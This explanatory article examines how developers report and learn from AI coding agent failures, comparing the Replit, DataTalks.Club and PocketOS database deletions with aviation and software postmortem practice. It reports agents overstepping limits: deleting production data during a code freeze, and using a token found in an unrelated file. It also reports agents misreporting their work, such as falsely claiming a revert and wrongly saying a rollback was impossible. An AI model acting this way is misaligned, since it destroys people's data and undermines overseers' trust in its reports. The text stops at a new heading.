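# How software developers report, collect and learn from AI coding agent failures

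## What counts as a practitioner report of an agent failure

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses software tools to edit files, run commands or call outside services, and acts on the results. Developers give coding agents ordinary work such as fixing bugs and setting up servers. Sometimes an agent deletes needed data, breaks a working site or runs up a bill, and the developer using it writes about the failure in public. The account may be a blog post, a forum thread, a post on X, or an entry on an issue tracker, the public page where a software project's users report problems. The best-known accounts, including those from a Replit user, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, describe deleted databases. Other people gather such accounts into lists and research datasets and try to learn from them.

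### What happens in one session

Earlier AI tools for programmers completed a line or suggested a function, and nothing happened until a person accepted the suggestion. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) trace the newer risks to tools that execute actions instead of only suggesting code. An agent runs in a loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting, with direct access to the file system and to a terminal, where developers type commands. The language model itself produces only text. The program around it reads that text, runs any tool the text specifies, and passes the output back to the model, which then outputs another tool request or a closing message to the user.

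Ines, an invented developer, maintains the booking site of a climbing gym. Testing a new form left about forty fake bookings in the database, and she asks her agent to delete them. The agent opens the repository, the folder that holds the site's code and its history. It reads the file that defines the bookings table and a settings file with the database's address and password. It then writes a plan to delete every booking without a payment, because the fake ones have none. It runs the command, and the output shows that 640 rows are gone. Six hundred of those were real bookings by members with a yearly pass, who book without paying. The agent edits a script so that future test bookings carry a label, and tells Ines that the test data is cleaned up.

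Ines thought the agent was working on staging, a copy of the site for testing changes. But the settings file still pointed to production, the live system that customers use, because she had switched the address the day before to look into a complaint and had not changed it back. Whether she can recover the bookings depends on how recent her backup is.

The agent could read the password in Ines's settings file without breaking into anything, because an agent that a developer starts from her own terminal usually runs with her permissions. It can read any file she can, including files that contain passwords and access tokens. An access token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission, so any person or program that has it can do whatever it allows. Many agents ask before they run a command, but users can approve kinds of command in advance or turn the questions off.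 If the password had belonged to a read-only database account, the same command would have produced an error message and no loss. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) treats agent failures in general as system failures, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tool access and delegated authority. It grades an agent's independence by the authority the agent exercised in the event, not by the product's marketing, which seems right because one product can run with or without a person approving each step.

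### Incident, near miss, failure mode, report

An incident is an event in which an agent's action harmed a real party. Losing the bookings is an incident even if Ines restores last night's backup, because the gym still loses whatever members booked that morning. A near miss is an event that would have done harm if someone or something had not stopped it. This would have been a near miss if the agent had stopped to ask for approval and Ines had spotted the production address in the command and refused.

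The harm can build up slowly and leave all the data intact. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up services on Microsoft's Azure cloud for a development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning about cost. Six months later the developer received a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30.

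A failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong, such as deleting the wrong data or claiming work that was not done. One incident can show several. Ines's agent deleted the wrong rows and reported success without checking what the rows were. Al Hasan and Biswas reproduce a real case from Claude Code's issue tracker that shows more failure modes. A developer told the agent to add new code to a production system without modifying anything that already existed. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. It then falsely reported that it had reverted the change. Separately, it added a library without checking that the library would run on the hosting service, and production crashed.

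A practitioner report is an account of an agent's failure by someone who was using the agent for real work. Ines's own write-up of her lost bookings would count. A journalist's article about Ines would not, because it is second-hand, and neither would a gym member's complaint about a vanished booking, because the member may not know that an agent exists. A researcher who sets up a fake booking site to see whether an agent will wipe it can show that a failure is possible (a demonstrated capability), but not that a real party suffered damage (realised harm).

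Reports and incidents need separate counts because one incident can produce several reports or none. A report is also only a claim about what happened. Kumar and colleagues require a supporting quotation from a source for every record in their registry, but they note that the quotation establishes only that the source made the claim.

### The agent's decision, the product's bug, the outsider's attack

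The same 640 rows could have been lost for several reasons, each needing a different fix. In the story, the failure was in the agent's decision, because the model chose a bad rule for picking out fake bookings and the program carried it out. If Ines had refused permission and a fault in the approval dialog had let the command through anyway, the cause would be a bug in the product around the model. If a stranger had typed an instruction into a booking's comment field and the agent had read and obeyed it, the cause would be an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

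Researchers who collect failures try to keep these causes apart. Al Hasan and Biswas study harm that arises in benign use, without an attacker. They excluded six agent frameworks from their data because user-interface bugs, local set-up errors and similar tool problems dominated the issue trackers. Kumar and colleagues reserve the label "safety failure" for events without an adversary. They use a different category for a case in which researchers made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data by sending a crafted email. They count that case as demonstrated rather than realised because nobody documented harm to a customer. They also separate events in which the agent acted from events in which a person acted on its output. If Ines had copied the delete command from a chat window and run it herself, the loss would have been the same, but the event would belong to the second group.

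It is hard to tell from the outside who or what acted. A developer who finds an empty database table may not know whether the model chose the command or the product mishandled her refusal, so her post will give her best guess. Kumar and colleagues, who had time and a codebook, still marked 113 of their 487 records as debatable on this question.

### Older ways of learning from stories

People who run complicated machines told each other about failures long before coding agents existed. In the 1980s the anthropologist Julian Orr studied the technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers. They told each other "war stories" about hard repairs, which *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992) describes as a vehicle of community memory. A war story includes both a fact about the machine and the situation in which somebody learned it, so listeners can judge whether the fact applies to the copier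 they are repairing. Brand quotes one from Orr's book in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*. After Xerox changed a circuit board, a short in one component made the copier crash and show an error code, but the instructions for that code didn't mention the component. Two technicians searched for the fault for four hours, until a second code, which appeared only sometimes, led them to the dead component. Anyone who had heard the story would know to keep running the machine until the second code appeared.

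The technicians told these stories to other technicians. Telling the stories earned them a reputation, since people who work alone get no credit for a repair nobody hears about. No rule protected the teller, and the technicians had reason to be wary of the company, whose managers thought the service manual was enough. One man kept his tips on a sheet apart from his manual because he feared that notes in the manual would suggest non-standard service.

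Xerox researchers later built a database called Eureka, in which technicians recorded tips as a problem, a cause and a solution, and experts vetted each tip before release. The technicians who helped design it turned down payment because they thought it would reward quantity, and asked for their names on the tips instead. A two-month French trial tested whether the tips improved later repairs, which can't be judged from the number of tips collected. According to Brand, the 40 technicians with Eureka had parts costs and service times about 10% lower than 40 similar technicians without it.

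In computing, Peter G. Neumann of the research institute SRI International started the RISKS Digest in 1985, under the sponsorship of the Association for Computing Machinery. Readers send in experiences, press reports and comments about harm from computer systems. The moderator selects from these and publishes them in issues that anyone can read, though the core readers have been computing professionals. Contributors usually sign their items and have no promise of confidentiality or immunity. Accuracy is checked informally, by the moderator and by readers who send in corrections. Many items come from people who noticed a failure or read about it, so only some would count as practitioner reports.

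Aviation has a far more elaborate reporting system. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. Its crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided hitting the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, opened a reporting programme in 1975, but according to the pilots' association AOPA, it had received no reports after six months. People hesitated to describe their mistakes to an authority that could discipline them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to discipline them, to take over, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began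 work in April 1976.

Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report unsafe events and hazards to the ASRS, which received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. The staff merge reports of the same event into one record, and an analyst may call the reporter to clarify details. The staff then remove everything that identifies the reporter and destroy the original report. Regulators, airlines and researchers use the resulting database, and a monthly newsletter, CALLBACK, publishes excerpts for people who fly and maintain aircraft.

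The legal protection has two parts, as Reynard, who directed the system, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA may not use a report in enforcement against anyone. It also waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. Reynard thought a reporting system might work without the waiver but not without the bar on using reports. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents, and the staff forward those reports to the authorities.

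NASA does not verify the voluntary reports it collects, and says they "cannot be considered a representative sample" of the underlying events. The FAA recommends using the reports to identify hazards but advises against using them to measure distributions or trends. The same limit applies to counts of agent failures. Even honest recollections can be inaccurate. The FAA notes that senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight data recorder's measurements.

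The ASRS consists largely of near misses and lesser slips because accidents are reported elsewhere. Public records of agent failures mostly describe actual harm. Kumar and colleagues' registry, which covers many kinds of AI agents, including some physical machines, has 92 records that involve no adversary. Of these, 87 involve realised harm, so at most five can be near misses. Developers who catch a bad command in time probably just refuse it and carry on working without reporting it.

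In software operations, a postmortem is a written analysis of an incident, its causes and the changes it calls for. Teams that run online services write one after an outage, usually with a timeline of what each person did and saw. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in a 2012 essay that engineers will give a full account only if they don't fear punishment for it, and Google's engineers made the same argument in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. In a "blameless" postmortem, the team assumes that people acted sensibly on what they knew, and looks for what made the mistake easy. Colleagues are the main readers, though some companies publish their postmortems. Engineers who describe their mistakes are protected by their employer's promise, which is weaker than a federal regulation. NASA warned that fear of liability can distort in-house reports at airlines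 even where staff have limited immunity, and that the rest of the industry learns nothing from these reports unless the company shares them.

A developer who posts about an agent on X has less protection than a pilot who reports a mistake. If Ines explains the loss fully, she tells her employer, its customers and strangers that she left a production password where the agent could read it. She therefore has a strong reason to mention the agent's bad rule and leave out the settings file.

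### From the event to a change

An account can pass through seven stages between an agent's mistake and a lesson: event, telling, spread, cataloguing, coding, inference and change. The event leaves traces in the database and the session log. Ines's telling is the post she writes that evening, mostly from memory. As the post spreads, other people shorten it, and 640 bookings may become "the whole database". Cataloguing begins when a volunteer or a researcher makes a record of the event, and that person has to notice that three posts describe the same one. Coding, as social scientists use the word, means assigning labels to the record, such as wrong data deleted, no attacker and realised harm. Somebody then draws an inference from many coded records, perhaps that agents often mistake production for staging. The change might be a new warning in the product or a new habit among its users. It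 need not wait for the other stages, since Ines can give her agent a read-only database account the same night, before anyone else has read her post.

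## What a first-hand account contains: three deleted databases

Jason Lemkin, Alexey Grigorev and Jer Crane each lost a live database when a coding agent deleted it, and each described the loss publicly within about a week. Lemkin lost his in July 2025 while building an app on Replit, a programming service. Grigorev, who runs the data engineering teaching site DataTalks.Club, lost his in February 2026. Crane's company, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its database in April 2026. All three eventually got their data back. Their accounts differ in how much a reader can check and in whom the author blames.

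### Replit, July 2025

Lemkin invests in software companies and runs SaaStr, a community for people who sell software by subscription. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) dates his first blog post about Replit to 12 July. Replit hosts a project's code and database together with the agent that writes the code. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a reposted article on the case, Lemkin spent nine days directing the agent as it built the screens for a database of business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code, meaning that nothing should change, but when he came back the contacts were gone.

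He hadn't watched it happen, so his account of which step went wrong relies on what the agent wrote when he asked. The permissions are clearer, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by SFist (2025) that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". The freeze seems to have been only an instruction in the chat, since nothing blocked the deletion.

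The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore databases and that every version of the data was gone. In his next post, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that the rollback worked. The agent's statement also contradicted a description of the function, quoted by The Stack, as including "any database changes". Accounts of the recovery differ slightly. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", while Masad, quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, called it "a one-click restore". Masad offered a refund, promised a postmortem and announced automatic separation of development and production databases.

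### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata, is the most detailed of the three accounts. He wanted to move a second website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where he already ran the DataTalks.Club course platform. He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from configuration files. Claude Code advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he put them in one setup to save perhaps five or ten dollars a month.

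Terraform keeps a list, called the state file, of the resources it manages. If something is missing from the list, Terraform treats it as not yet built. Its destroy command deletes whatever is on the list. On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev let Claude Code run Terraform from a new computer while his state file was still on the old one. Terraform started building a second copy of everything. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the old resources with the new ones.

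The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. It then wrote that it could not finish the deletions the slower way and would run `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev saw the message, thought it logical and let the command run. The command deleted the database, the network around it, the servers and the automatic backups.

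Fortune (2026) names "a small setup mistake on a new laptop" as the root cause. That mistake led to the duplicates, but the command to clean them up became destructive only when the agent put back the missing file from the old computer. Without that file, the same command would probably have removed only the duplicates.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev could see in AWS's event list that a backup had run at 2 a.m., but he could not open it. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his cloud costs, and the support staff found a copy that his console did not show. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. He describes a reply from AWS but mentions none from Anthropic.

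### PocketOS, April 2026

The third account is Crane's long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Rental companies use PocketOS for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was doing what Crane calls a routine task in the staging copy of the system. It encountered a mismatch in login credentials, then found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and used the token to send one request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

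The request deleted a volume, which is a virtual disk. The volume held PocketOS's production database and also the database's backups, because Railway stores a volume's backups on the volume itself. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that Railway never warned him the token could also delete volumes, and that Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

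The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He published his post about thirty hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover newer data. PocketOS eventually got the data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*.

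Crane's post is an unreliable source on Railway's reply. He quotes its chief executive, Jake Cooper, telling him on X that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but later writes that Cooper has not personally responded in public. Perhaps he did not count the first message as a response, but a reader who sees only one of the two passages will be misled.

### Command output, memory and the agent's word

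The strongest evidence in Crane's post is the request, which he prints with the token removed and the volume's identifier cut short. Railway could compare it with its server records. His statement about the backups is also easy to check, because he quotes Railway's documentation. His explanation of why the agent acted is much weaker, because he seems to have taken it from the agent's later answer to him. He writes that the agent decided on its own initiative to "fix" the problem by deleting a volume, and the answer contains nearly the same sentence, with quotation marks around the same word. The Verge warned its readers to be careful because some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

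AWS's staff, who relied on neither Grigorev nor the agent, looked at the request their system had received and confirmed that it asked for the deletion of everything, including the backups. The row count comes from the restored database. The times in Grigorev's timeline are approximate, and his memory is the only source for what he thought when he read the agent's message. The most important step in the story is the agent replacing the state file. Grigorev did not notice this when it happened, so he must have worked it out afterwards, but he does not explain how.

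Lemkin posted screenshots of his conversation with the agent. They are good evidence of what the agent wrote, but weaker evidence of what happened in the database. For example, the agent wrote that recovery was impossible, and Lemkin learned that this was false only when he tried a rollback.

A log can record an event accurately without showing which program caused it. In March 2026 a user reported that Claude Code was wiping unsaved changes to a project every ten minutes. Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, called the evidence thorough. It included more than 95 log entries at exact ten-minute intervals and a live reproduction of the fault. Monitoring also appeared to show that only Claude Code was touching the files. The user later found that one of their own tools, which they had left running for a test, was wiping the changes.

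### Blame

Crane and Grigorev both lost their backups because the provider deleted them together with the database. Crane lists this among Railway's failures and complains that the company buried the warning in its documentation. Grigorev lists it among his own failures, since he had assumed the backups would survive and had never fully tested whether he could restore one.

Crane gives one section to Cursor's failure and a longer one to Railway's, which he calls "arguably worse". He leaves the model's responsibility for a later piece, but stresses that he was paying for the best model on the market, so no vendor could tell him to buy a better one, and that he had written safety rules for it. He says little about his own part. He had stored the token, but writes that he would never have done so if he had known what it could do. He doesn't discuss why an agent working in staging could read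 the file with the token, or why his newest separate backup was three months old. In *Bad Vibes*, a furious blog post about the case, Alvim (2026) accuses him of trying to shift responsibility for his own decisions onto a program.

"This incident was my fault," Grigorev writes. He had let an agent run commands he should have reviewed, and the database had too little protection against deletion. He also reports that the agent had advised him against the shared setup, a detail he could easily have left out. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he calls the episode a bit embarrassing because he teaches Terraform.

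Lemkin had fewer parties to blame, since one company, Replit, supplied the agent, the database and the hosting. In his posts, he treats Replit as a single actor that "goes rogue". He grants that every tool has flaws, then asks how anyone could use one in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database".

Grigorev's version is more convincing than Crane's, partly because he includes facts that count against himself. But an author who takes the blame can also leave things out, and Grigorev's list of lessons omits a serious error by the agent. He gave it the old folder for comparison, but it started using the folder's state file and then ran a command that deletes everything listed in that file. The two men also wrote for different readers. Grigorev wrote for people who learn engineering from him. Crane had customers to answer to and had contacted a lawyer, and he ended his post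 by asking reporters to get in touch.

A reader can mostly understand the loss without deciding who was to blame. The deletion at PocketOS happened because an agent sent the request, a token allowed it and a service carried it out without confirmation. If any one of these had been different, the database would have survived that Friday. The facts Crane reports support this explanation even if, as Alvim thinks, Crane is mainly to blame.

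### The agent's "confession"

After Lemkin found the database gone, he asked the agent, according to Tom's Hardware, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent said yes and listed what it had done wrong. SFist describes screenshots that include the phrase "catastrophic failure of judgment" and the agent's admission that it had "panicked".

Lemkin had already mentioned the deletion, its extent, the lack of permission and the freeze in his question, so the agent's agreement adds no information about them. The agent's claim that it panicked is new, but no log could confirm it. A day earlier, the agent had written an apology email at Lemkin's request, and he thought the email contained lies or half-truths.

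When a user asks why an agent deleted something, the language model generates its answer from text that includes the earlier conversation, the commands and their output, and the accusing question. The program keeps no separate record of reasons that the model could look up. The model has also learned from a lot of writing in which people apologise after accidents, and chat models tend to agree with their users. It would therefore probably produce a fluent admission of guilt whatever had led to the command.

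Researchers have tested models' explanations of themselves in simpler settings. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong. In their written reasoning, they justified the choice on other grounds and consistently failed to mention the pattern. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum and another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

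Neither study involved an agent that had just deleted something, so they don't measure how often such an agent's explanation is wrong. They do show that a model's account of how it reached an answer can be clear and plausible but wrong.

Alvim goes further and writes that an agent can no more confess than "a beetle walking on a keyboard". The comparison is right about guilt, but it goes too far if it means the agent's account is worthless. Unlike the beetle's typing, the account draws on the record of the session, so it can contain true statements about what happened, although it is difficult to tell which ones are true.

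Crane's example shows how to sort them. His agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not read Railway's documentation, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. The session record would settle the last two claims, because it would contain any page the agent opened and everything the user asked for. It could confirm the guess only if the agent wrote down its assumption before it sent the deletion request.

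The agent also quoted a rule it had been given against destructive commands in git, the program that stores a project's history. Crane presents the answer as a list of the safety rules the agent broke. But deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule as quoted did not cover it, though its intent was clear. The four faults the agent listed at the end describe carelessness, such as acting without understanding, and most of them would fit almost any accident. Still, Crane says the quoted rules match his project's and Cursor's own, which suggests that the model had received them and that a missing rules file was not the cause.

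An explanation is more useful when it points to evidence that others can check. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's answer to a user who had lost most of the files on a Mac. In the user's log, Claude found a command that deleted three project folders and, at the end of the same line, `~/`, the user's entire home directory. Anyone can read that line and confirm that Claude is right about what the command did, but it is still unknown why `~/` was there.

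An agent's statements before it acts are also better evidence than its statements afterwards. Grigorev's agent announced `terraform destroy` and gave its reason before anyone accused it of anything, and the model then generated the command from text that included the announcement. Turpin and colleagues' results suggest that the stated reason may be incomplete, but its omissions are still informative. The agent argued that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created, and didn't mention which state file was now in place.

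### The 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer using Claude Code on Windows reported a loss that can be explained without the agent's own account of its motives. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. According to Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), the agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place and wrote its own script to delete the old mirror.

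The old mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary Windows folder but leads to another folder elsewhere on the computer, and these led to the developer's live files. The agent had written the script in Python, with a check to stop it from following symbolic links, a different kind of pointer. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the check did not catch junctions. The script therefore followed them and deleted the files they led to.

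This explanation has independent support. According to a thread on Python's discussion forum, *Add os.junction & pathlib.Path.junction_to*, Python classifies junctions as directories, not as symbolic links. A script that checks for symbolic links will therefore miss a junction and carry on. Anyone with a Windows computer can test this by making a junction to a folder of junk files. A human programmer could easily make the same mistake.

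The size of the loss is less certain. The script logged 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. The developer subtracted the 7,332 files that belonged to the mirror and took the remaining 48,218 to be live. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale, and the developer's Reddit post has since disappeared.

The script also destroyed most of the project's git history, and the developer had no current copy on another machine. Commenters on Reddit rightly told him he should have kept one, though it might not have saved everything. The surviving git index, a list of the files git was tracking, had only 7,221 entries. Many of the other deleted files may have been git's own storage or data he had never put under git.

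The agent reported the damage by writing, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." Unlike the answers Lemkin and Crane received, this message was not a reply to an accusation, and it came with a log the developer could use to check it.

### What a reader needs to diagnose a case

To diagnose a case, a reader needs to know the exact command, what it acted on, what instructions the agent had at the time, whether a person approved the command, and what the agent's credentials allowed. The reader also needs the session record from just before the command, which matters more than anything the agent wrote later. None of the three accounts has all of this.

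| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and target | Described by the agent afterwards | `terraform destroy`, run with the old state file | The request itself, slightly shortened |
| Instructions | A code freeze | Requests in Grigorev's paraphrase | "Routine task", plus rules the agent quoted afterwards |
| Session before the command | Screenshots of the chat | One message announcing the command | Missing |
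| Approval | None, according to Lemkin | Grigorev saw the message and let it run | Missing |
| Access | Production data, from a development setting | The whole platform, including backups | Any operation on Railway, according to Crane |

Crane does not say in his post about PocketOS whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands, which could change the diagnosis. If he had and Cursor did not ask, the product had a bug. If he had let it run commands without asking, it worked as configured, and the fault lay in the agent's choice and the token's permissions.

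Grigorev's account doesn't include the exact words he used to point the agent to the old folder. He remembers offering it for comparison. If he wrote something looser, such as "here is the Terraform folder", the agent could reasonably have taken that as a request to put the old state file back, and its error was running the destroy command afterwards without checking what it would delete.

Lemkin's account leaves out what the agent had seen in the minutes before it deleted the database. Researchers later rebuilt the incident to test a suspected cause, which the agent's explanation, "I panicked", could not help them identify.

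## Where accounts are posted and how they change in retelling

Crane's long post about PocketOS doesn't make clear whether Cursor needed his approval to run commands. He addressed this in a later message on X, which a commenter copied into a discussion on Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers. He wrote that the agent "wasn't autonomous" and that Cursor was in plan mode, which his long post describes as a setting in which the agent can only read until the user approves its plan. If he remembers the setting correctly and had approved nothing, both the model and a restriction in Cursor failed. One commenter thought he was lying, and two others said they had seen coding agents make changes in similar modes.

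### What each channel asks for

A developer who wants a database back has to write differently from one who wants readers.

| Channel | What the format asks for | Who answers | How long the record lasts | What gets rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker or vendor's forum | Identifiers, times, steps | The vendor's staff and other customers | Years, though a bot may close the thread | A precise request |
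| Reddit | A story with a striking title | Other users, mostly under pseudonyms | Until the author or a moderator removes it | Upvotes |
| Hacker News | Usually a link to an account published elsewhere | Programmers, sometimes the author | Years | Technical detail and self-criticism |
| X | A short claim or a long article, often tagging a company | Anyone, including executives | Until the author deletes it | Reposts and press interest |
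| Personal blog | Whatever the author likes | A few regular readers | As long as the author maintains the site | Reputation |
| Company chat | A quick message | Colleagues | As long as the employer keeps messages | A quick fix |
| Internal review | A timeline, causes and planned changes | Engineers and managers | Years, inside the firm | Changes that prevent a repeat |

Readers have copied Crane's text, so it would probably survive if he deleted it, unlike the vanished Reddit post about the 48,000 files. For example, a thread on a forum for the FreeBSD operating system reproduces his opening and gives the address of his post on X.

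A clear report on a vendor's forum can go almost unnoticed. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer posted *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) on the company's forum to report the loss of a production database. The customer had tried to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleted the wrong one, using the same type of request as Crane's agent. The post gives the volume's name, identifier and the approximate time, and asks whether Railway can recover the data. It does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through the company's dashboard. Some weeks later, a bot marked the thread as solved because it was inactive.

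Crane publicly tagged Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. Railway recovered his data and extended the 48-hour window to cover the request his agent had used. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" even for customers who haven't set up backups. This seems to conflict with what the employee had told antjanlaban. Perhaps the employee did not know about these backups, or perhaps Railway attempts such a recovery only when a case gets enough public attention. The thread doesn't show whether antjanlaban ever got the data back.

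Other customers cited the PocketOS story to press Railway for answers or help. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum linked to Crane's post and got confirmation of the new grace period. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad, who had lost a business's bookings and financial records to a mistaken database command, asked for the same help as PocketOS. Someone replying on the forum refused. Railway could restore the whole volume that PocketOS had lost, but it could not undo a single command run inside a working database.

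The customer, docrocket-mad, also read too much into Railway's blog post, writing that it explicitly notes that disaster backups had saved PocketOS even though PocketOS had configured no backups of its own. The post, by Abdelwahab, reports the recovery but does not explain how Railway did it, and it does not say that PocketOS had configured no backups.

### Reasons to speak and to keep quiet

Crane hoped to get his data back and attract reporters, and he also wanted to warn other customers of Cursor and Railway. When a commenter on Hacker News suggested that X pays authors for engagement, Crane replied, "Naw, we just want people to know." Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that he had made money from the post.

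The response shows why others might keep quiet. One commenter could not find PocketOS on Google and suspected the post was written to provoke anger, but another then found company news going back to 2021. Many blamed Crane for the loss, and several complained less about the mistake than about his refusal to admit any part in it. One said he would never trust his data to a company that wrote such a postmortem, which is probably the most worrying comment for a firm that stores its customers' bookings. A commenter on The Daily WTF, a humour site about bad software, called Crane an idiot in a mock "root cause analysis".

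Crane owns his company and could decide for himself to accept this. An employee usually needs permission to publish, and the employer has to consider customers who may not know that an agent can reach their data. Lawyers also often tell clients to say little while a claim is possible, though Crane published after contacting one. The other side can use a public admission against the client.

### Amazon's meeting of March 2026

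Large companies review many failures that outsiders never hear about. Amazon says it reviews incidents "irrespective of customer impact" through an internal process called Correction of Error. These reviews could therefore include near misses, which public records mostly lack. Outsiders learn about the reviews from leaks and from the company's replies.

On 10 March 2026 Amazon's retail engineers met to discuss a series of outages. The Financial Times had seen a briefing note for the meeting, and SoylentNews (2026) reposted the newspaper's report from the technology site Ars Technica. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, emailed staff to ask them to attend the weekly meeting, which is normally optional. According to the report, he also told them that junior and mid-level engineers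 would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the note changed before the meeting. The Financial Times saw two versions, and the later one no longer mentioned generative AI as a factor. Roytburg also cites documents obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon told Roytburg that the meeting was routine and denied introducing new approval rules.

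In a public rebuttal, Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. "Unrelated to AI" is hard to accept when the advice came from an AI tool, though Amazon has a point, because a person acted on the advice and no agent broke the site. Roytburg quotes Amazon's sentence with "an agent" where Amazon's page has "an AI tool", so either Amazon reworded the sentence or Roytburg misquoted it.

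An earlier dispute concerned a 13-hour outage in December 2025. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a cost calculator for cloud customers, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild the calculator's environment. The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the Financial Times that AI errors had caused two outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected its cloud division, AWS. But according to the Financial Times, Amazon also said that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if Amazon counts only the services that customers use. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* mocked the company for publishing two such corrections in three weeks.

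The March story became simpler as it spread. According to Fortune (2026), the security consultant Lukasz Olejnik wrote on X that Amazon was holding "a mandatory meeting about AI breaking its systems", and Elon Musk replied, "Proceed with caution." But in the leaked email, Treadwell had only asked people to attend, and the briefing note listed AI-assisted changes as one factor among others.

Paywalls and website rules also affected which version people read. In *Amazon holds engineering meeting about GenAI based outages*, a discussion on Lobsters, another programmers' site, a user flagged the original article as a broken link because it required a subscription. The obvious replacement, Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, had a web address longer than the site's 250-character limit. Someone eventually found the Ars Technica reprint.

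The leaked documents are good evidence that a senior manager at Amazon connected AI-assisted changes with outages, but poor evidence of how many outages AI contributed to. The published quotations come from a meeting note and emails, not from the reviews of individual incidents, which could be used to determine that number.

### PocketOS, retold

Crane's post says that an agent doing a routine task in staging used a Railway token to delete one volume, which held a database and its backups. Later reports changed nearly all of these details.

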